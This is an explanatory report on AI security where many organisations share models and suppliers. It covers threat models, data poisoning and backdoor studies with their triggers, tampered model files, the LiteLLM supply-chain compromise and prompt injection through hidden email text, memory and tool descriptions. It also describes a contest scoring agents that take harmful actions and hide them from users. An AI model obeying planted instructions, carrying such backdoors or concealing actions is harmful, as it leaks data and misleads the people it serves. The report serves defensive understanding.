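# Cyber security in shared AI adoption: threats to AI systems and their data, common standards and incident sharing

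## What is an AI security risk, and why does it matter more when AI is shared?

An AI system is a trained model together with its data, the software around it, the servers it runs on and any tools it can use. An AI security risk is the possibility that someone steals, corrupts or disables one of those parts, or uses it to reach the people and records connected to it. Organisations have defended ordinary computers against this kind of harm for decades, and most of what they learned still applies, but AI adds some new problems. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, attributes these problems to the fact that models learn from data, behave probabilistically and, in some cases, act with a good deal of autonomy. If a model has learned to mistranslate a word, for example, a programmer can't fix it by correcting a faulty line of code,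 because no single line causes the error.

### The parts of an AI system

Suppose the foreign ministries of ten countries use the same translation and document assistant. An official in Lisbon uploads a draft fisheries agreement in Portuguese and asks for a French version that keeps the wording of earlier agreements. The program on the official's screen sends the draft to a server in a commercial data centre. A search component there retrieves the earlier agreements from the ministry's archive and passes them to the model with the draft. The model uses all of these documents to write the French text, which the assistant files and emails to a colleague.

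That short exchange depends on six things:

- Training data: the millions of translated documents from which the model learned, many of them from the public web.
- Weights: the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds a copy can run the model or alter it.
- Software: the application itself, plus packages that other firms and volunteers wrote.
- Hosting: the cloud company's servers and the accounts that control them.
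- Retrieved documents: the archive, including papers that outsiders sent in.
- Tools: here, the filing system and the email account. An AI system that takes actions through tools is an agent.

The ministry directly controls only the archive and the tools, and its control of the archive is limited because other people write much of what goes into it. Tools increase the possible harm because they let an AI system act. In March 2026, according to the same OECD-hosted essay, Banco Santander and Mastercard announced a live payment that an AI agent had carried out from end to end inside a regulated bank.

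### The basic vocabulary

Security specialists sort harm into three categories. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and the assistant breaches it if a user in one ministry can get it to reveal another ministry's negotiating draft. Integrity means that nobody has altered a system or its data without permission. An attacker who adds false translations to the training data (data poisoning) might teach the model to translate "shall" as "may", which in a treaty turns a duty into an option. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and an attacker can prevent this by flooding the servers with huge documents on the morning of a summit. In a comment in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, Bushra AlBlooshi of the Dubai Electronic Security Center says these categories are too narrow, because attacks on computers can now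 endanger lives.

Whether the assistant is secure depends on who attacks it. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what access they have. One threat model for the ministries would describe a foreign intelligence service that wants negotiating positions and can email officials but has no account on the system. Another would describe a disgruntled contractor who has a password to the servers. A defence that stops the intelligence service may not stop the contractor, so a buyer learns very little from a claim that a product is "secure" without a threat model.

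The intelligence service, for example, might email the ministry a document containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward recent drafts to an outside address. If the assistant would follow the instruction (a failure known as prompt injection), it has a vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. If the drafts go out, the ministry has had a security incident, an event that harmed confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a mail filter blocks the outgoing message, the event is a near miss. The flaw is the same in both cases, and an engineer could learn nearly as much from the near miss, but only if somebody notices and records it.

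### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

People use "AI security" to cover both attacks on AI systems, such as the hidden line in the emailed document, and attacks that use AI, such as the fraud against the engineering firm Arup. Criminals used faked video and voice messages to persuade Arup's staff to pay out millions, which they could have done even if the firm had owned no AI. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, pointed out in a World Economic Forum case study that the criminals never got into the firm's networks.

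Failures can also be accidental. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals around the world. The World Economic Forum calls it the largest IT outage in history, puts the losses at an estimated $5 billion, and blames dependence on a small number of critical providers. The outage did not involve AI, but it is probably the best illustration so far of how one supplier's mistake can affect customers worldwide on the same day.

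The categories overlap because an attacker can use one AI system to search for flaws in another. This report mainly covers attacks on AI systems. It also covers accidents that spread through the same suppliers or that the same people have to report and repair.

### What organisations share

Ten ministries using one assistant is an obvious case of shared adoption, but much sharing is harder to see. Two ministries may buy rival products that both call the same underlying model. Unrelated developers may train on the same public dataset, and competing services may rent servers from the same cloud company. Governments also share on purpose, signing joint contracts to get a better price or training one model across several countries' data because no country has enough of its own.

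The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes the city of Copenhagen and German federal agencies moving towards sovereign or regionally managed clouds, partly because of worry about foreign control of their data. This changes whom they depend on but does not necessarily reduce sharing, because if every agency in a region moves to the same regional cloud, they will again have a common provider.

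### Why sharing changes the risk

Suppose ten agencies each use a different provider. Each provider has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, and a compromise always reaches the customer. The expected number of victims is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year. The chance of at least one victim is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The chance that all ten are compromised in the same year is 0.02¹⁰, which is effectively zero.

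If all ten move to one provider with the same 2% chance, the expected number is still 0.2, but nothing happens in 98 years out of 100 and all ten suffer losses at once in the other two.

| | Ten separate providers, 2% each | One common provider, 2% | One common provider, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected victims per year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one victim | 18% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of ten victims at once | about 1 in 10¹⁷ | 2% | 0.5% |

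Sharing therefore makes incidents rarer but larger. An agency that cares only about its own losses should be indifferent between the first two columns, because its own chance of a loss is 2% either way. The difference matters only if ten simultaneous losses do more harm than ten losses spread over the years.

Ten ministries would plausibly suffer more harm if their assistants were all compromised at once than if each were compromised at a different time. A ministry whose assistant fails alone can borrow a neighbour's, and specialists can help one victim more easily than ten. An intruder who reads both sides' drafts in a negotiation also learns more than the two sets would reveal separately. If a simultaneous loss does *m* times as much harm as ten separate ones, the common provider breaks even when its yearly chance of compromise is 2% divided by *m*, or about 0.67% if *m* is 3.

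A large provider might well manage that, because it can afford a round-the-clock security team that no single ministry could pay for. If that spending reduces the risk to 0.5%, the common provider has a quarter of the expected victims, as the table's last column shows. The alternative to sharing is often a thinly staffed public office running its own servers. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 23% of respondents from public bodies and international organisations rated their own cyber resilience as insufficient, compared with 11% in the private sector.

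The shared provider is a richer target, since one break-in yields ten ministries' papers, so better-funded attackers will try harder and its risk of a breach may rise above 0.5%. The comparison also overstates the benefit of using ten separate providers, because they are seldom fully independent. If all ten rent from one cloud whose compromise would expose every customer, and the chance of that compromise is 0.5% a year, then the chance of ten victims at once is at least 0.5% a year, however many contracts the ministries sign. The arithmetic alone cannot settle whether to share, because a buyer also needs to know how much safer the common provider is and which parts the supposedly separate providers have in common.

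### Why each party spends too little

A provider bases its security spending on its own potential losses, but its customers bear many of the losses from a compromise. Suppose a compromise of the assistant would cost the provider €1 million in repairs and lost business and each of the ten ministries €900,000, for a total of €10 million. An extra safeguard costing €40,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a compromise from 2% to 1%. This would reduce expected losses by €100,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the provider would save only €10,000 a year and each ministry €9,000, so none of them would buy it alone. Each ministry would also prefer to let the others pay, since the safeguard protects all customers whether or not they contribute.

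Five of the ministries could split the cost and still save money, which is the basic economic case for acting together. They could also write the requirement into a joint contract, or make the provider liable for customers' losses so that it bears the whole €10 million. Concern for its reputation already gives the provider some incentive to improve security, because leaking ten governments' papers may cost it far more than the repairs. That incentive is weaker where customers cannot tell how secure a product is and cannot easily switch to another.

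The evidence that this happens in AI is mostly expert judgement. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. One of its priorities is public investment in security measures that companies "cannot justify commercially", partly because AI laboratories face hostile states that no single firm can hold off. Several contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing, and the paper acknowledges that its recommendations could enlarge that market. The argument about who bears the loss does not depend on the contributors' judgement, but any claim about the size of the shortfall does, because the paper did not measure it.

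Customers do not seem to be pressing suppliers very hard. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 15% of all businesses and 48% of large ones review the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers. Spending may also be low because the risk is hard to price. Fewer than half of the chief executives in the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey thought their organisations invested enough in cyber security, and the Forum points to this difficulty. It would hold spending down even at a firm that bore the entire loss.

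### What adopters say about security

The most quoted figures on AI adoption and security come from the World Economic Forum's yearly survey, and people often quote them loosely. The 2025 edition used answers from 321 qualified respondents, collected in September and October 2024. It asked which of several technologies "will most significantly affect cybersecurity in the next 12 months", and 66% chose AI. The option's full label covered generative AI, malicious use of AI, and AI-driven detection and response. Respondents who expected AI to improve defence would therefore have chosen the same option as those who feared it, so the 66% measures expected importance and does not show how many were worried. *Securing innovation* (Creese and Joshi) reports the result as 66% of organisations expecting AI to "significantly impact" cyber security, which also omits that respondents were choosing one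 technology from a list.

The companion figure is more reliable: 37% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them.

A year later that share was 64%. The World Economic Forum reports that its 2026 edition drew on 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, about two-thirds of them senior executives, surveyed between 25 August and 1 October 2025. The jump is large enough that some of it is probably real, though the two samples differ in size and may differ in makeup. The 64% combines 40% who review their tools periodically with 24% who do so once.

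For the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum asked respondents whether each of seven risks had "increased, decreased or stayed the same" over the past year. 87% said that AI vulnerabilities had increased, the highest share for any risk on the list, compared with 77% for fraud and phishing and 54% for ransomware. The text states that these 87% identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk, but respondents were not asked how much each risk had grown. Someone who thought AI vulnerabilities had risen slightly and fraud had risen sharply would still count towards the 87%.

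The risks people see as rising are not necessarily the ones that worry them most. Chief executives in that survey ranked AI vulnerabilities second among their concerns, while chief information security officers left them out of their top three. Asked which generative AI security issue concerned them most, 30% of the chief executives chose data leaks, 28% chose the growing abilities of attackers, and 15% chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves.

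Adopters look much less prepared in official British figures. DSIT's breaches survey, conducted from August to December 2025, covered 2,112 businesses chosen to represent the whole economy, including very small firms. It found that 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of those had security practices in place to manage the risks. The 24% is not directly comparable with the Forum's 64% because the group includes firms that were only considering AI, but the gap suggests how much a panel of leaders can differ from ordinary firms.

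Whether security appears to hold back AI adoption depends heavily on which answers a survey offers. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* surveyed 3,500 UK businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. It asked those not using AI, "Which factors, if any, prevent you from adopting AI in your organisation?" and asked users the same question about the past. Overall, 71% had found no use for AI and 60% lacked the skills. Security does not appear among the published answers. When YouGov asked small UK businesses that use software for their top barriers to AI adoption, 51% named data security and privacy, behind reliability and accuracy at 65%. In DSIT's 100 follow-up interviews, data security was one of the most common challenges in deploying AI safely, but most businesses said their concerns had neither prevented nor delayed deployment.

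Two surveys from October 2026 differ in a similar way. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reported that security leaders worried most about attacks on AI systems. Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, reported on a survey by the technical publisher O'Reilly in which security teams worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing and other attacks. Both concerns are called "AI security", even though an employee who pastes a confidential draft into a chatbot is not attacking anyone.

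Opinion surveys can measure what managers believe and which procedures they say they have, but not how often attackers succeed or whether a review before deployment would have caught the hidden line in the emailed document. Even a survey that asks about actual breaches, as DSIT's does, captures only those that organisations noticed and were willing to report. Incident records have different gaps. Polls of executives also cannot supply the two figures the ten ministries would most want before signing a joint contract: the provider's actual yearly chance of compromise and the number of its customers that a single compromise would reach.

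## How can tampered data or models harm everyone who reuses them?

A developer who trains a model on text from the public web cannot read most of that text, and a ministry that uses the finished model usually cannot find out what the text contained. An attacker can therefore harm every later user, without breaking into any of their systems, by altering the training data, a finished model, or a software package that connects the model to other programs.

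### How data poisoning works

Suppose an attacker wants the ten ministries' translation assistant to weaken any treaty about one particular strait.

1. Planting: the attacker posts a few hundred bilingual pages on websites that developers are likely to collect. Every page mentions the strait and translates "shall" as "may".
2. Collection: a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) saves the pages, and some of them get past the developer's filters for junk.
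3. Training: the model learns to predict its training text, so its weights come to link the strait's name with the mistranslation.
4. Activation: a year later an official uploads a draft that names the strait, and the translation contains the same error.

The strait's name is the trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. The assistant translates everything else correctly, so a ministry that tested it on a sample of old treaties would probably find nothing wrong.

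Other kinds of poisoning make a model worse overall. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of label flipping, in which an attacker replaces correct answers in the training data with wrong ones. A developer has a fair chance of noticing the general drop in accuracy during testing, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

A backdoor's trigger can be a word or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also cites work in which the trigger is fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on new data. An organisation could set off such a backdoor just by fine-tuning a model on its own documents.

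Getting poisoned text into training data is harder than writing it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. When they replaced existing comments with poisoned text, 71.9% of it survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of that survived a set of filters that one open developer uses. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall estimate of about 0.13%.

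At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible for a program that posts comments automatically. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need roughly 6,300. The researchers did not post anything on live websites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. Advertisements can't be used this way because the crawler's saved copy of a page doesn't contain their text.

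### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data to poison a model. That would make large models very hard to poison, since 0.1% of one billion documents is a million documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

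They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest saw 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

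The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. To make a poisoned document, the team took up to 1,000 characters from the start of a genuine one, added the trigger, and followed it with 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it as soon as the initial training ended, whereas many other behaviours show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

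To measure the attack's effect, the researchers gave each model 300 passages it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is a score for how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not work reliably at any model size, but with 250, the rise was above 200 by the end of training for all four sizes. With 500, the curves for the four sizes nearly overlapped.

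The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. They would make up 0.000025% of the corpus of one billion documents. The older assumption involved one million documents, which is 4,000 times as many.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted other behaviours. In one test, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it would comply with harmful requests when it saw the trigger and refuse them otherwise. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This second behaviour is much more worrying than gibberish, but the attacker would have to get into a fine-tuning dataset, which developers usually check more carefully than web text. (A partner in a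 joint training project might already have that access.)

The study's main limitation is that the team planted only very simple behaviour in the initial training. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading ones, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. They did find that more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

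Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting any chosen page into the dataset may limit attackers more than the number of documents they need, since an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

### Harmful behaviours and later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, tested whether the effects of poisoned data survive post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models standard helpfulness and safety training. Three of the four attacks survived. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, and another made it repeat private text from its prompt. The third needed no trigger and made the model favour a particular product or false claim for everyone who asked about it. The fourth, which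 was meant to make the model comply with dangerous requests after a trigger, did not survive safety training. The model often responded to that trigger with incoherent text, and the researchers suspect that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

The two studies roughly agree on the gibberish attack. Most of the gap between Zhang and colleagues' 0.1% and the later study's 250 documents comes from the amount of poisoned data each team started with. When Zhang and colleagues used less, the gibberish attack still worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens, which is a little over twice the 420,000 tokens in the later study.

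In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, and so effectively controls the machine.

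They tested two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might well occur on Anthropic's computers without the attacker's help. Using a ministry's name as the trigger would let an attacker target that ministry without accessing its systems.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as a programmer's note mentioning that this path calls for this command. With the file-path trigger, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, while the imitation conversations succeeded on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues think the prose may teach the model a false fact, which later training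 in how to respond does not correct. The prose is also harder to spot, and so harder to filter out.

For the 92.7% figure, a prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so it does not mean that 93% of runs end in a compromise. If an agent issued the command in only 5% of tries, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The measure is still reasonable for a widely used agent that will meet the trigger many times.

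The attack also used a large number of poisoned documents, 500,000, which made up 0.1% of the training text. When the team used only 2,500, the punctuation trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. They did not test the more effective file-path trigger with that few documents.

Graf and colleagues also tested poisoned text with a milder aim. They trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the company the attacker had chosen.

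| Study | Largest model | Planted behaviour | Share of training text | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | Obeying dangerous requests after a trigger | 0.1% | No measurable loss of safety |
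| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Preferring one company | 0.1% | Preference up 2.6 points, from 19.0 before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running a command, file-path trigger | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts, at least once in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running a command, punctuation trigger | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts, at least once in 32 tries |

Nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a seriously harmful behaviour that survives post-training. Ten times as many had a small effect in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and one determined person could still write that many with the help of a language model.

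The studies disagree about how model size affects vulnerability. In Graf and colleagues' tests, post-training removed more of the effect from larger models, while the command backdoor grew stronger with size, from 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect leading commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, though they could not afford to check. The two teams planted different behaviours in different ways, so extending either trend to a model a hundred times larger would be rash.

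### Tampered models and software

An attacker can tamper with a model that other people download, rather than with its training data. Anyone can copy an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the result under a plausible name. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the expense of training gives people a strong incentive to reuse each other's models, which rewards anyone who compromises a popular one. For their own tests, they downloaded two backdoored models from the public repository Hugging Face. Both had "backdoor" in the name, but a criminal would presumably not label a model that way. If the ministries' supplier built its assistant on a backdoored copy, all ten ministries would receive the backdoor in the same update.

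A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide code in the file that runs when someone loads the model. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used for model files, allows this because a pickle file can include instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers and a description of them. A ministry might get perfect translations from an infected model while the malware copies its archive.

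The best-documented recent case involved LiteLLM, a free software package that many AI applications use to send requests to different models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions. They had gained access to the project's account on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026). The malicious code collected cloud keys, access tokens and other credentials.

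SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, reports that the exposure began at 10:39 UTC and lasted about forty minutes. That was long enough to cause harm, because automated systems at many organisations fetch the latest version of a package whenever they rebuild their software. After the package was removed from PyPI, the stolen keys still worked until their owners replaced them.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* links the attack to the group TeamPCP. The group had compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua, on 19 March, and tools from another security company, Checkmarx, on 23 March. Aqua confirmed that intruders got in because it had not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack.

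The damage is usually put at more than 2,500 organisations. *Compromised LiteLLM Packages* cites the security company CloudSEK for this figure and describes the organisations as potentially affected. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes all the cases to the LiteLLM compromise.

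That is probably wrong. CPO Magazine reports SOCRadar's finding that 95% of these organisations had already been exposed through Trivy, and that the records of stolen data begin on 19 March, five days before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. On those numbers, only about 125 organisations were exposed through LiteLLM alone. The 2,500 figure is a better estimate for the whole campaign, but it counts organisations whose credentials may have leaked, whether or not anyone used them.

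### Records, hashes and signatures

A record of data origin shows where each training document came from and when the developer collected it. If a website later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can remove its pages and work out which models were trained on them. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of the same page over time.

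But a record of origin does not show whether the text has been poisoned, since an attacker can post a comment under an article in a respected newspaper. Filters also have to catch almost every poisoned document, because so few are enough. If a developer collects 2,500 of an attacker's gibberish documents and a filter removes 90%, the remaining 250 are enough for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

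A cryptographic hash can show whether a file has changed since the hash was calculated. It is a short string computed from the file, and changing even one model weight produces a completely different string. A ministry can calculate the hash of the model it downloaded and compare it with the one the developer published. This check fails if an attacker controls the page where the developer publishes the hash, since the attacker can replace both the model and the hash. It also fails if someone tampered with the model before the developer calculated the hash, because the published hash will match the tampered file.

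A digital signature protects against the replaced web page. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the secret key's holder approved exactly this file. **A valid signature proves who published a model, not that the model is clean.** A developer who unknowingly trained on the poisoned treaty pages would sign the backdoored model, and every ministry's check would succeed.

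In the LiteLLM case, the new files would also have passed a check that the package came from the project's own account. A hash check would have protected an organisation whose systems accepted only the earlier version, 1.82.6, because they would have rejected the new files. However, such systems also reject security fixes until somebody updates the list of accepted hashes.

### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

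File scanners look for hidden code, and Microsoft calls malware scanning and traditional software security the first line of defence against it. Scanners cannot find a backdoor in the weights, because weights are only numbers and look the same to a scanner whatever the model has learned.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's AI red team (a group that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses), built a scanner for this second problem. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. It then searches the output for recurring strings and tests them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and give replies that are more predictable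 and quite unlike its normal ones. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because a fragment is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The team tested it on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed backdoors when the trigger did not stand out among the recurring strings or did not make the final list of ten candidates.

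Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 clean models. Suppose a repository holds 1,000 models and 10 have backdoors. The scanner might find 9 of those, but it could also wrongly flag anywhere from zero to nearly 200 clean models. Someone deciding whether to delete a flagged model would need a more precise estimate of the false alarm rate.

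The test models were also fairly easy cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted nearly all the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, with a fixed phrase as the trigger. The search for triggers does not require knowing what the backdoor does, but the final step used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Someone scanning for an unknown behaviour would need a measure that detects it.

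*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test used plain sampling without the scanner's special prompt or later steps, so it doesn't show how often the scanner would miss such a backdoor. But it suggests that memorised examples are of little help in finding a trigger that is a topic or a tone. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, which also worked on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data, may be hard to find for the same reason.

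Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave, without looking for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that simple detectors of this kind separated normal from backdoored behaviour almost perfectly in controlled test models, but might fail on another family of models or on a backdoor that an attacker had trained to evade them.

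All of these methods need access to the model's weights, so ministries that reach the model only through a supplier's servers would have to ask the supplier for the results. They can still control the agent's actions. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolation, allowing only approved commands, and having a person confirm risky ones. These measures work whatever the trigger is, as long as the harm is an action that somebody can recognise. They would probably stop an agent from downloading and running a stranger's script, but nobody would think to block a translation that has "may" where the original had "shall".

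## Why do AI assistants follow instructions planted in what they read?

An attacker can misuse the ministries' assistant without altering its training data, weights or software, because the assistant reads email from strangers and any of those emails can contain an instruction. Hashes, signatures and backdoor scanners don't detect this attack, since the model is exactly what its developer released.

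Prompt injection is direct when the person using the assistant types the injected instructions, for example to get around the developer's rules and see another ministry's drafts. It is indirect when somebody else plants them in an email, document or web page that the assistant later reads. An indirect attacker needs no account, and the victim is a user who asked for something harmless.

### One stream of text

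When an official asks for a summary of an email, the application joins the developer's standing instructions, the official's request and the email into one prompt. The model receives this prompt as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can put labels around the email to mark it as outside content, and can train models to respect the labels, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. A sentence in the email that sounds enough like a genuine instruction can have the same effect as one.

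In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this flaw with an older one that programmers have learned to prevent. Many websites use the language SQL to give commands to their databases. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL into a surname field can change what the command does. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with an empty slot for the surname and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out what the command means without using the surname, then treats the surname as data even if it looks like a command.

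A language model does not fix the meaning of its instructions before it processes the email. It also cannot ignore what the email means, as a database can ignore what a surname means, because it needs the meaning to write the summary. Some users even want the assistant to act on outside text, as when an official says, "Book whichever room Marta suggests in her email." The assistant cannot rely on a rule of grammar to distinguish Marta's suggestion from an attacker's.

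David C concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges for them. OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes widely used lists of software risks, called it an "unresolved problem", as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

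### How one email can leak a file

Suppose an official in Lisbon asks the assistant to summarise an email about a fisheries conference. The sender has hidden a request for the latest draft agreement below the agenda, in white text on a white background. When the assistant opens the email, the hidden request enters the prompt with the rest of the text. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it searches the archive, finds the draft and emails it to the sender. It then gives the official an accurate summary of the agenda, with no sign of the leak.

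The leak requires three conditions:

- Untrusted input: the assistant reads text that an outsider wrote.
- Private data: it can open the ministry's archive.
- A way out: it can send email to an outside address.

Removing any one of them prevents the leak. An assistant without access to the archive has no draft to send, and one that can email only colleagues can't send it to the attacker. But even without email, an assistant that can open web pages can pass information to whoever runs the website.

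An attack can do harm without sending data outside the organisation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which text planted in a marketing email makes an assistant mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. An attacker who only wants to distort a summary doesn't need the assistant to have any tools.

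### Memory and permissions

Many assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* defines memory poisoning as an attack that gets malicious content into those notes, where it can go undetected and affect future conversations. For example, an assistant might save a false address for the ministry's legal office from a sentence planted in an email. Weeks later, after the official has deleted the email, the assistant sends a draft meant for the office to that address. Attackers have reportedly started doing something similar. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the security company Check Point on attackers who plant configuration files that agents load and trust in every session.

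The damage also depends on what the assistant has permission to do. The ministries' assistant needs to email colleagues, but whoever installed it may have let it email anyone because that was the default setting.

Planted text can also come from tools, because a model learns what a tool does by reading a description that the tool's maker wrote. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with an add-on that offered a random fact each day. After the user installed it, the add-on changed its description to include instructions about WhatsApp, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. SmarterArticles argues that approval prompts were irrelevant because the agent used a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved.

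Broad permissions also make ordinary software bugs worse. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that researchers at Manifold Security found such a bug in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but never checked that the click was real. Any other browser extension could fake a click and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking", this happened silently. The attack didn't require fooling the model, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction would have been just as exposed.

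### Contests between people and agents

The scenario with the contract deadline comes from a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. A contestant controlled one part of what the agent read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed it.

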